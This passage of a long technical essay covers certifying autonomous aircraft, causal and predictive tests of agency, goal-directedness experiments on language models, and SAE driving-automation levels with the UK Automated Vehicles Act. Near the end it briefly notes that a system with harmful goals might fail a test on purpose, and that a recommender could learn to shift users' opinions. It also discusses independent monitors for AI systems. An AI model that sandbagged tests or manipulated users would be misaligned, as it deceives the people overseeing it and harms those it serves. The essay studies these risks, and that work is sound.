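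But we also judge pilots on what they ought to have known. Not seeing a danger is a poor excuse if the pilot never looked. An agent with no beliefs about danger would satisfy the formula trivially. The comparison with human pilots therefore supports checking both an agent's choices and how it gets its beliefs.

### When beliefs are false

Suppose the drone that takes account of other pilots' intentions is flying north, and an aeroplane is flying south straight towards it. A gust tips the aeroplane's left wing down, and the drone's sensor unit reports that the aeroplane's pilot intends to turn left. The drone turns left, to the west. The aeroplane's pilot follows the rule and turns right, which is also west. The two aircraft may now collide, although the agent satisfies every property that the team verified. The simpler agent, which always turned right, would have avoided the aeroplane.

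Fisher, Dennis and Webster reply that engineers should analyse the accuracy of beliefs separately and combine the results. For the simpler agent, the argument would have three parts:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| If an aircraft approaches head-on, the agent soon believes this | Tests of the sensors |
| If the agent believes this, it chooses to turn right | Model checking |
| If the agent chooses to turn right, the drone turns right in time | Mathematical analysis of the autopilot, simulation and flight tests |

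If all three are true, the drone turns right whenever an aircraft approaches head-on. The researchers reason similarly about a robot that searches for earthquake survivors. They proved that if the robot believes it can leave an area, it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. If they also assume that its sensors and motors work, they can conclude that either the robot will find anyone who is there or the area really is empty. That assumption fails if a survivor is buried under rubble where the sensors cannot detect them.

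This division of labour is sensible because the model checker can check its part completely. But the whole argument is only as strong as its weakest part. For a drone, that is probably sensing, given that small drones did much worse in Chen and colleagues' simulations when they could not see behind themselves.

### Learned software has no list of beliefs

The method also requires beliefs and goals that a checker can read, which neural networks lack. Fisher, Dennis and Webster acknowledge that the reasons for a network's actions are often opaque.

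*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2020) suggests using readable programs for high-level decisions and limiting learned software to tasks that suit it better, such as recognising objects in images. Engineers can then design the rest of the system to stop the learned part's mistakes from spreading. But someone has to write the rules for the readable programs, which is difficult when experts cannot explain how they make a decision.

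If a network does make the decisions, engineers can constrain it with checkable rules, such as a monitor that switches to a safer alternative. In *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) point out that the monitor and the switching logic then need to be verified too.

Recent examples for cars are the 2025 monitor for the highway car and the 2026 run-time checks on Autoware. For aircraft, *Integrating Neurosymbolic AI in Advanced Air Mobility* (2025) surveys ways to combine neural networks with explicit logic. In some, networks support logical reasoning, and in others, logic guides a network's training. Logic used only in training does not guarantee what the network will do afterwards, so a certifier can rely on it less than on a rule that can block an action in flight.

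Like RSS, even a rule that can block actions is no help if the software fails to detect the other vehicle.

### Rules and airmanship

A company that builds an aircraft for human pilots must show that the aircraft and its systems are safe, but it may assume that a qualified crew will fly it. Pilots are licensed separately. The manufacturer of an autonomous aircraft also supplies the pilot, so the two processes merge. Webster and colleagues noted that British policy required drones to be at least as safe as crewed aircraft, but that regulators had not yet said how a manufacturer could show this for autonomous decisions.

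In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020), Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues propose dividing an autonomous system into three layers for this purpose.

| Layer | Task | Example in aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Respond continuously to the surroundings | Autopilot |
| Rules | Follow written rules in normal situations | Rules of the Air |
| Principles | Decide what to do if no rule applies or a rule should be broken | Airmanship |

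The 2011 agent had its plans for obeying the head-on rule and its plans for breaking it in the same program. Separating the two sets of plans would let a regulator first check compliance with the rules, then examine when and why the software may break them.

The principles layer is likely to be the hardest to certify, because someone has to decide which outcomes are worse. Some cases are easy. A drone that is about to crash should leave its permitted area to come down on empty land, and tell air traffic control, rather than stay inside and hit people. Speed limits are a harder case. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues note that German law at the time did not allow drivers to exceed the speed limit even in a life-threatening situation. A self-driving car programmed to speed up to save a life would therefore have broken the law in Germany, even if the choice seemed obvious to its programmers.

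Regulators would also have to state requirements for automated systems that they can leave unsaid for people. For example, an automated air traffic control system could keep all aircraft apart by never letting any take off. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues therefore want specifications to include the amount of traffic that a system must handle.

### A licence for a machine

Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues suggest finding out what else a specification should include by looking at how authorities license people for the same job. They consider both what the authorities test and what the authorities assume.

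| Quality in a human pilot | How to assess it in software |
|---|---|
| Physical skill, such as landing smoothly | Simulation and tests of individual skills |
| Knowledge of procedures and regulations | Scenarios in which the software must apply them, or formal verification |
| Understanding which rules matter most | Verification of the software's priorities if they are explicit, or scenarios in which rules conflict |
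| Common sense and self-preservation, which licensing assumes | Explicit requirements, each with its own check |

A written exam would be a poor test, because software could memorise the answers without being able to use them. The last row may be the most useful. No examiner asks whether a pilot would crash on purpose, or whether they know that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts. A pilot may also recognise an unfamiliar noise as a bad sign. A manufacturer that copied only the tested parts of a pilot's licence would miss all of these. However, some human problems, such as a pilot being too proud to accept criticism, should not need testing in software.

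A licence can also be limited to certain conditions. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes that authorities approve particular combinations of use and context, then revise the list as evidence accumulates. The paper compares this to the way the US drug regulator first approves a drug for limited uses. Testing would begin in the laboratory, continue in the real world under close control, and end with monitored use.

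Their example is a delivery drone that lands on the spot if it loses its wireless connection. This seldom happens in suburbs, but concrete buildings block the signal more often in cities, where the drone might land on a delivery robot. An authority could therefore approve the drone for suburbs while engineers look for safe landing places in the city, such as roofs.

Software that keeps learning after approval is harder to certify, because it may stop behaving as it did when an authority tested it. Tate and colleagues conclude that most such systems would need continuous certification.

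The FAA seems less keen on comparing software to pilots. Its 2024 AI roadmap emphasises "treating AI as a tool, not a human", The Air Current reports. According to Airways, the aim is to keep accountability clear and avoid misconceptions about what AI can do. The roadmap also treats "learned" AI, which is fixed once trained, separately from AI that is still learning.

This is less of a disagreement than it appears, because Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues use pilot licensing mainly as a source of requirements. A regulator could adopt those requirements and still hold the manufacturer responsible for everything the software does. The word "licence" would mislead people, though, if they took it to mean that software that passed the tests also had the common sense that examiners take for granted in people.

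### What aviation standards accept as evidence

Manufacturers usually get software approved for civil aircraft by meeting the objectives of the DO-178C standard. Developers write requirements, trace the code back to them, and show that the code meets them. A supplement, DO-333, adapts these objectives for formal methods, so that a proof can supply some of the evidence.

A Gwendolen agent seems fairly well suited to this approach, because a reviewer can trace the plan for turning right to a Rule of the Air, and AJPF can check that the whole program obeys it. But the evidence has to concern the software that flies the aircraft. If the aircraft runs a different program, written in a language such as Ada, checking a Gwendolen version shows only that a model obeys the rules. VIPER had a similar gap between its proofs and its chips. Webster and colleagues suggest either flying the checked program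 itself or using formal methods to derive the final code from the verified design. They present their results as one piece of evidence among many, since the sensors, autopilot and aircraft would all need certification too.

Machine learning fits this approach badly, because a network's behaviour comes from its training data rather than from code written to meet a requirement. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* calls this a new challenge. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US government report on work from 2021 to 2024, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

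The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write ED-324/ARP6983, a standard for machine learning in aircraft. In August 2025, they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). It is still a draft, and EUROCAE's target is now 31 December 2026.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published more detailed guidance. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask how developers chose and labelled their data, whether the data are representative, and whether the system works on new inputs and in unusual conditions. It also calls for monitoring after approval and a realistic role for people, and warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

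EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation. Separately, in June 2026, EASA released a draft concept paper that extends its guidance to "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. A software pilot would belong to this category. The draft also covers symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit logic and knowledge.

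A summary of the draft, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes it as non-binding. Instead of linking requirements to code, developers would show that the training data are correct, complete and representative, and that the model works in situations outside those data. They would also declare an operational design domain, the conditions the system is built to handle. An investigator might be unable to say which rule produced an output, but could say whether the system was operating within its declared conditions. EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of such a system.

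According to the summary, symbolic AI would need its own assurance, because a reasoning engine draws conclusions that nobody wrote down. EASA distinguishes symbolic AI from traditional programs, in which people write every rule. It is unclear which category a Gwendolen agent fits, because engineers write all its plans but the agent chooses among them as it runs. If EASA counted it as a traditional program, the existing software standards might be enough.

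For aircraft with no human overseer, the draft proposes "delegated oversight", in which an independent system watches the AI. A readable agent might suit this role even if a neural network flew the aircraft, because a model checker could show in advance which reports would make the agent intervene. The agent would need its own sensors, or at least an independent check on the network's sensors. Otherwise, any aircraft the network failed to detect would also be missing from the agent's beliefs.

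## A causal test for whether a system makes decisions

A Gwendolen agent's decisions are easy to find because its programmers put them in a separate program. A neural network has no such part. It turns inputs into outputs, but so does a thermostat, and few people would say a thermostat makes decisions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experiment to tell decisions from other outputs. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy (the rule that determines what it does in each situation) if its actions influenced the world differently.

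For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit acts as it does because of the outcome, since it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not that size because of the outcome, since it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

### The mouse on the ice

To apply this definition, an experimenter needs a model that describes what would happen if things were different. A causal model does this by listing variables and describing how each one depends on its causes. An intervention sets a variable from outside, regardless of its usual causes, which separates causes from correlations. For example, a barometer's needle moves with the weather, but turning the needle by hand does not change the weather.

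In the paper's main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse lands where it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. A mouse that goes right can get the cheese by landing on the right when the cheese is there, or by slipping to the left when the cheese is there instead:

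0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

A mouse that goes left succeeds with probability 0.30.

The model has ordinary variables for the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a matching "mechanism variable", which describes how its value comes about. The mechanism is the mouse's policy for the choice, the chance of slipping for the position, and the chance that the cheese is on the right for getting the cheese. The test is to change either the chance of slipping or the chance that the cheese is on the right, and see whether the policy changes.

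The mouse has to be able to learn of the change, so Kenton and colleagues suggest imagining many rounds, with the mouse learning from each. If the experimenter moves the cheese in a single round after the mouse has formed its habits, the mouse will go right as usual, whatever its goal. If the cheese is mostly on the left for many rounds, a mouse that wants cheese will learn to go left.

| Chance of landing where it chose | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it goes right | Success if it goes left | Best choice |
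|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |

If p is the probability in the first column and q the one in the second, going right beats going left by (2p − 1)(2q − 1). When the ice is so slippery that p is 0.5, this difference is zero for every q. A mouse that wants the cheese then has no reason to change its choice when the cheese moves, so the experimenter cannot distinguish it from a device that always goes right. A system's failure to adapt is evidence against agency only if the change altered which action was best.

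### Finding decisions and goals

In this example, the experimenter already knows which variable is the decision and which is the goal. Kenton and colleagues also give algorithms for working this out from experiments. In outline:

1. Take two variables, A and B, and hold all the others fixed. Vary A and see whether B responds. If it does, draw an arrow from A to B. Repeat this for every pair, including the mechanism variables.
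2. For each arrow from A's mechanism to B's mechanism, make everything that depends directly on A ignore it. Check whether B's mechanism still responds. If it does, A matters for its own sake and not just as a means to something else.
3. Make everything that depends directly on B ignore it. Check that B's mechanism stops responding. If it still responds, it is not doing so because of B's consequences.
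4. If the arrow passes both checks, label A a goal and B a decision. Decisions and goals connected by such arrows belong to the same agent.

Suppose A is whether the mouse gets the cheese and B is the mouse's choice. Nothing in the model depends on A, so step 2 has no effect and the mouse still responds when the cheese moves. In step 3, the mouse's position no longer depends on its choice, and the mouse stops responding. Getting the cheese is therefore a goal and the choice is a decision. If A is the mouse's position instead, step 2 makes getting the cheese independent of that position. The mouse then has no reason to respond to how slippery the ice is, so its position is only a means.

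The main theorem is that these steps recover exactly the right decisions, goals and agents if five assumptions hold:

- Each connected group of decisions and goals belongs to a single agent.
- Agents respond optimally to every change the experimenter makes.
- An agent with several equally good policies always picks the same one.
- Only decisions respond in the way that steps 2 and 3 detect.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any way, as long as chance plays no part.

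Two more theorems give conditions under which researchers can translate between a diagram of mechanisms and a diagram of decisions and goals without losing information.

Real systems will rarely meet all five conditions. Few learn to respond optimally to every change, and nobody can rewire most of the variables in an economy or a person. The fourth condition also nearly assumes the conclusion, since it rules out anything that passes the test without being a decision. When some conditions aren't met, the algorithm can still find decisions, as long as the model includes what the agent cares about and the experimenter can make changes that matter to the agent. But the algorithm may also mislabel other things as decisions.

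### Where the system ends

If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. The thermostat does not adapt, so by this definition it is not an agent. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its designers together are an agent.

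The same applies to most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The policy is usually frozen once training ends.

| System | Does it adapt when its actions have different effects? |
|---|---|
| Thermostat | No |
| Thermostat and its designers | Yes, if the designers know of the change |
| Frozen trained policy | Generally no |
| Policy and its training process | Yes, if it is retrained under the new conditions |

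Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. The test is therefore useful for finding out where a system's goals came from, but less useful for establishing whether a finished product makes decisions. The ACAS Xu networks would not count as agents when considered apart from their training process, and it seems the Gwendolen agent would not count when considered apart from its programmers. If a fault reversed the controls, the Gwendolen agent would still choose "right" when an aircraft approached head-on, unless somebody had written a plan for that fault. Yet Fisher, Dennis and Webster treat such a program as a clear example of a system that decides for itself.

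The result also depends on how finely the model divides a system. In actor-critic learning, the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor takes the action with the best prediction. If the model includes both components, the algorithm finds two agents: the actor, which seeks a high prediction from the critic, and the critic, which seeks to predict accurately. If the model merges them, the algorithm finds one agent, which seeks reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate. However, treating the critic as the only agent would wrongly suggest that the system is not trying to influence the world.

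Leaving out a variable can have a similar effect. Suppose a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds it, and its readings are either correct or not. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is a decision, correct readings are the goal, and the thermometer is neither. The thermometer becomes the decision if the model leaves out the blueprint, and the goal if it leaves out the readings.

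### Language models that adapt within a conversation

A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, but its responses can still depend on earlier text in the conversation. Suppose an experimenter has it play the mouse game for many rounds in one conversation, with the results of earlier rounds still in view. Halfway through, the experimenter moves the cheese to the left, and after a few failures the model starts going left. Has its policy changed, or is it still a frozen policy?

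The model has changed its policy if "policy" means the rule it follows in a given round, but not if it means the fixed function from the whole conversation to the next action, because the same function has received a different input.

The repeated-rounds version of the test supports the first answer. Kenton and colleagues apply it to a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly chooses among options and learns which give the best rewards. The program's code never changes, but its choices in later rounds depend on earlier results, and the test classifies those choices as decisions. By the same reasoning, a language model that adapts within a conversation would be an agent without any further training. It would not be an agent if the experimenter cleared the conversation after each round, because nothing would carry over. The result could also change if the developer gave the model a memory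 that lasts between conversations.

This ambiguity is part of a more general problem. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that *Discovering Agents* never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. They describe a mouse that sees where the cheese is and goes towards it. The algorithm finds an agent if the cheese's location is treated as a mechanism variable, but not if it is treated as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes, although the causal structure is the same. Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt worked on both papers.

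### Agency as a way of predicting behaviour

An older approach, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, does not require interventions. An observer who takes the "intentional stance" predicts what a system will do by assuming that it acts rationally on beliefs and desires, while one who takes the "physical stance" uses the laws of physics. As *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) describes this view, the intentional stance is justified when it gives better predictions. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, whereas saying that it wants to reach the ground does not.

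Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. They describe a system's behaviour either as that of a device, which reacts to its inputs by fixed rules, or as that of an agent, which pursues a goal with occasional mistakes. If both are equally likely at the start, then:

P(agent, given the behaviour) = A / (A + D)

A is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the agent descriptions, and D is the same average over the device descriptions. In the most general version, shorter descriptions count for more, so the test favours whichever kind of description compresses the behaviour better. A thermostat is a borderline case because the device description "heat when cold" and the agent description "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The network that picks moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game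 Go, is easier to describe by its goal of winning than by its long list of weights.

Orseau and colleagues tested the formula on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the probability that it was an agent was a few in a billion. When it went straight to a balloon, the probability was about 99.9%. It also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. When it headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, it was classified as a device if agents had to keep a single goal, but as an agent if they could switch goals.

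Kenton and colleagues raise two objections. First, when a system makes only one choice between two options, there is nothing to compress. Second, because the formula considers only what a system actually does, it may count the rock in the pipe as an agent. A defender could reply that longer observation would help, since one rock is unlikely to fit every pipe, but that means waiting for conditions to change naturally instead of intervening to change them.

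MacDermott and colleagues also start from prediction, but they measure goal-directedness by degree. For a given goal, they consider every level of success that a system could achieve. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume nothing else about the system. The score depends on how much better the best of these policies predicts the system's actions than random guessing does:

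score = largest average of [log(probability of the action under the policy) − log(1 / number of possible actions)]

If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best policy gives that move a probability of 80%. The average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

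On the original ice, the clockwork toy that always goes right would also score 0.69, because going right happens to be best. Moving the cheese would reveal the difference, since the toy would still go right. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be unreliable when conditions change, and suggest also calculating it after interventions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69 too, though they note that a minus sign would fix this.

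The choice of goal matters even more. Any deterministic system gets the maximum score for the goal of producing exactly the outputs it produces, so scoring a language model on its own text would reveal little. A low score may also only mean that the system was pursuing a goal nobody tested. The score measures the evidence that a system is pursuing a goal, not how strongly it is motivated. In one test, the best possible policy for reaching a goal region one square long scored 37.8, while the best policy for a region four squares long scored 18.9, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence.

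*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes an alternative that is easier to compute. It calls a policy goal-directed if the policy is close to optimal for many "sparse" reward functions, which reward only a few outcomes. By this measure, a system with a complicated goal, such as keeping dozens of quantities in balance, might seem less goal-directed than it is.

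### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

Some researchers doubt that any such test can be objective. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that contains none. Every route is equally good, so searching looks the same as wandering. MacDermott and colleagues proved that their score is zero for any goal a system cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that every possible behaviour in this maze therefore scores zero, so a score of zero does not show that the mouse lacks the goal.

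In another of their examples, two mice compete for one piece of cheese, and one mouse moves away from it. This mouse may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. To tell which, the second mouse has to reason about what the first believes, including what the first believes about the second. Models that include such beliefs about beliefs quickly become too large to compute.

They also ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Interventions such as swapping the cheese for another kind or feeding the mouse first can help answer this. But each answer allows a finer question, so no finite set of experiments can identify a goal in every detail. This is a good reason to test for particular goals, such as avoiding being switched off, instead of asking what a system wants in general.

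Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make a broader argument. They take an agent to be something that has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that each of these depends on a prior choice:

| Property | What somebody must choose first | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | What belongs to the system | Whether a stick is part of the person holding it |
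| Source of action | Which causal variables to include | The choice of variables in *Discovering Agents* |
| Goal | Which goals are meaningful | A broken thermostat that always sets 20° could have the goal of setting 20° |
| Adaptation | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, but the policy itself never changes |

They call these choices a frame of reference and conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to one. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) similarly questions whether we can, in principle, tell agents from non-agents. Its companion, *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), argues that researchers should study thermostats as if they were agents, even if thermostats lack something that true agents have.

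Abel and colleagues leave a proof and a formal definition of frames to later work. Their second row also rests on a point that Kenton and colleagues had already made, so the row qualifies the causal test more than it refutes it. They go too far in calling the choice of frame arbitrary. A car's speed is relative to a frame too, but traffic police have good reason to measure it against the road. An auditor can likewise choose a frame to suit the question, as long as they state it in the report.

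### Tests on language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested whether models use their full abilities on a task. A weak model may fail however hard it tries, so they compare its result with what its own abilities should allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

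In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy. To estimate the model's ability, the researchers separately asked it for the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it chose blocks with errors of that size. If random towers average 15 cm and the model's ability would allow 17 cm, it scores 0.5 for building 16 cm towers.

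They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. All took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. These models are long out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

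The formula would also underestimate the ability of a model that made as little effort in the single-block test as in the larger task, so the model could score 1 without trying hard at either. Everitt and colleagues assume that models make more effort on small tasks. They also measure only the goal stated in the prompt, so a model that cut its measurements short because its training had rewarded brevity would just look unmotivated.

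Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, came closer to the causal test. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate a text grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way and the model needed a key, it picked up the key in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model picked it up in 17% of runs.

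This is fairly good evidence that the model usually collected the key because of what the key did. The remaining 17% suggests another influence, and so does the direction of the model's non-optimal moves in that version, 75% of which were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from text about games to associate keys with progress. But a simple device with the rule "if there is a door, fetch the key" would also have adapted. To rule that out, an experimenter would need to try many kinds of change, including some the model is unlikely to have met in training.

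Arghal and colleagues also looked for the model's beliefs. A Gwendolen agent stores its beliefs in a list, but the researchers had to train a separate classifier to reconstruct the grid from the network's internal activity. It identified about 70% of the squares correctly. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed grid, as were 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid. This suggests that many of the mistakes came from wrong beliefs about the grid rather than the lack of a goal.

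However, about 87% of the moves were optimal on the real grid, so the real grid predicted the model's behaviour better than the reconstruction did. The researchers also altered the model's internal activity as if the model or the goal square had moved. This changed the model's choices only when they altered every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. They have therefore not shown that the model acts on the beliefs they decoded.

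### What an auditor could establish

Kenton and colleagues examine a recommendation system designed not to try to change people's opinions. It maximises the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks. An earlier analysis judged this design safe, but if developers build the user model from past clicks, its predictions may reflect how earlier recommendations changed people's opinions. The system could then learn to exploit those changes.

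An auditor could test this with simulated users. The developer would train the system once with users whose opinions shift in response to what they see and once with users whose opinions never shift, rebuilding the user model each time. The auditor would then compare what the two versions recommend to users with the same current opinions, since otherwise a difference might only reflect changed opinions. If the recommendations differ more than they normally do between repeated training runs, this is evidence that training adapts recommendations to their effect on opinions.

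If they do not differ, the auditor learns less, because shifting opinions may not have affected which recommendations were best, as with the mouse on very slippery ice, or the simulated users may have been unlike real people. The experiment also requires the developer to retrain the system. An outsider who can only talk to a finished language model can tell it about changes and see how it responds, but this tests only how it adapts within a conversation. Arghal and colleagues also warn that a system with harmful goals might behave well, or fail a test on purpose, when that served its goals.

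The test also would not necessarily show whether a person or a machine is in control. Kenton and colleagues consider a robot that helps a human and shares the human's goal, but must infer the human's preferences. This case breaks their first assumption, and the algorithm assigns all the decisions to a single agent. An auditor could establish that somebody was making decisions in pursuit of that goal, but not which decisions were the human's.

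## Levels of driving automation and Britain's legal test of self-driving

It can also be hard to separate a person's decisions from a machine's in a car. A driver and a driver-assistance system may both be steering towards the middle of the lane, but after a crash a court needs to know which of them was driving. Engineers and lawmakers avoid this problem by assigning roles in advance. The best-known scheme, J3016 from the standards body SAE International, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead has a single pass-or-fail test for vehicles.

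### Who does which part of the driving

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021 version) starts from the "dynamic driving task". This is everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The task excludes decisions about where and when to travel, so a satnav that picks the route automates none of it.

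To count as driving automation, a system must perform part of this task on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking doesn't count, because it acts only briefly and doesn't change the driver's role. Ordinary cruise control doesn't count either, because it holds a set speed without responding to the car in front. A car with only these features is at Level 0.

Even a system that performs the whole driving task may break down or reach the limit of its operational design domain. A motorway system might reach that limit at the exit, or when it can no longer detect the lane markings. Somebody or something must then perform the "fallback", by taking over the driving or bringing the car to a stable stop, for example on the hard shoulder.

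The levels follow from how the human and the system divide these jobs while the system is on.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Operational design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A user who is ready to take over | Limited |
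| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

"Unlimited" means all roads and conditions that a typically skilled human could reasonably manage, so a Level 5 car may still pull over and wait out a blizzard.

For the person in the driver's seat, the biggest change comes between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 they must monitor the road and the system throughout, while at Level 3 they need only be "receptive", meaning able to notice and respond to an alert or an obvious fault. SAE compares this to hearing a telephone ring without having monitored it. If a tyre bursts, a Level 3 user should notice the car pulling to one side, but they need not notice the glass falling out of a door mirror.

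A Level 3 system must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after it asks the user to take over. It must also handle emergencies itself, because a person who has not been watching cannot take over instantly. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, makes this point in SAE International's interview *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021).

### What a level records

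A level records the role that the manufacturer designed for the human, not how well the system drives. SAE International states that levels are "assigned, rather than measured", and that no complete set of tests could establish which level a feature has. If a Level 3 user falls asleep, the feature stays at Level 3 and the user's official role is still to be ready to take over. If a Level 5 car meets a road it can't handle, it does not automatically drop to Level 4. One bad drive therefore doesn't disprove a level, though a single collision could disprove a property such as "the car never hits the car in front".

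In J3016, roles depend on a feature's design together with the instructions to the user, and each level sets only minimum capabilities. Suppose two manufacturers sell cars with identical software that can watch the road and pull over safely when something fails. One designs its feature for a driver who supervises at all times, and says so in the manual, while the other tells occupants that they may sleep. The first feature would presumably be Level 2 and the second Level 4.

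A system at a lower level can be harder to build than one at a higher level. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather is much harder to build because its operational design domain is much more complicated. A level without a domain therefore gives a buyer very little information, and SAE wants people to state both.

A manufacturer can't choose any level it likes, though. A feature that sometimes needs a remote person to perform the fallback does not meet the Level 4 definition. Wendling adds that a company claiming Level 3 for a feature that needs a watchful driver would risk serious liability, and that its competitors would probably point out the false claim.

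The level also determines which people an engineer must include in the model. A proof that a Level 2 car avoids collisions needs assumptions about a driver who is watching the road, just as the proof about the warehouse cart needed the operator's reaction time. At Level 3 the assumptions are about a person responding to an alert, and at Level 4 the fallback needs no person. But the level does not specify which property to prove, and it does not show that any of these assumptions is true.

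### The 2026 edition

The September 2026 edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* replaces most of the old short names for the levels with longer descriptions. Level 2, formerly "partial driving automation", is now "driver support for steering AND speed, with continual driver supervision necessary", plus driver intervention when needed. Level 4, formerly "high driving automation", is now automated driving "under defined conditions, with human driving not needed to mitigate risk".

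SAE warns that these descriptions are not the definitions, which appear later in the document. The new edition still defines levels by the role each party is meant to play under the design and adds a note that J3016 is not a safety standard.

*Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is technically equivalent to the 2021 text. It is listed as due for revision, and work on a successor began in August 2023, according to the project page of DIN, the German standards body. A UN working group on automated driving has the new SAE text on its agenda for a meeting in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation.

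### Britain's definition of "autonomously"

J3016 avoids the words "autonomous" and "control". SAE objects that people use "autonomous" for anything from Level 1 to Level 5, and that the word hides whether a car depends on outside help. It objects to "control" because engineers, lawyers and the public mean different things by it. Saying that a driver "does not have control" might wrongly suggest that the driver has lost all authority over the car.

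The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* uses both words but defines them. Under section 1(5), a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment and not an individual controls it, and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". As a formula:

autonomous = E AND NOT C AND NOT M

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| E | Equipment of the vehicle controls its motion |
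| C | An individual controls its motion |
| M | An individual monitors the vehicle or its surroundings, with a view to immediate intervention in the driving |

Control means control of the vehicle's motion, so a passenger who chooses the destination does not control the car. Under section 44 of the UK Parliament's Act, "equipment" includes software, as well as electronic equipment outside the vehicle that interacts with equipment inside it. A car that relies on a distant computer can therefore travel "autonomously" under British law, whereas SAE would call it "cooperative".

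The formula gives these answers for four kinds of vehicle:

| Vehicle | E | C | M | Autonomous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-free driver assistance with a driver who watches the road | True | False | True | No |
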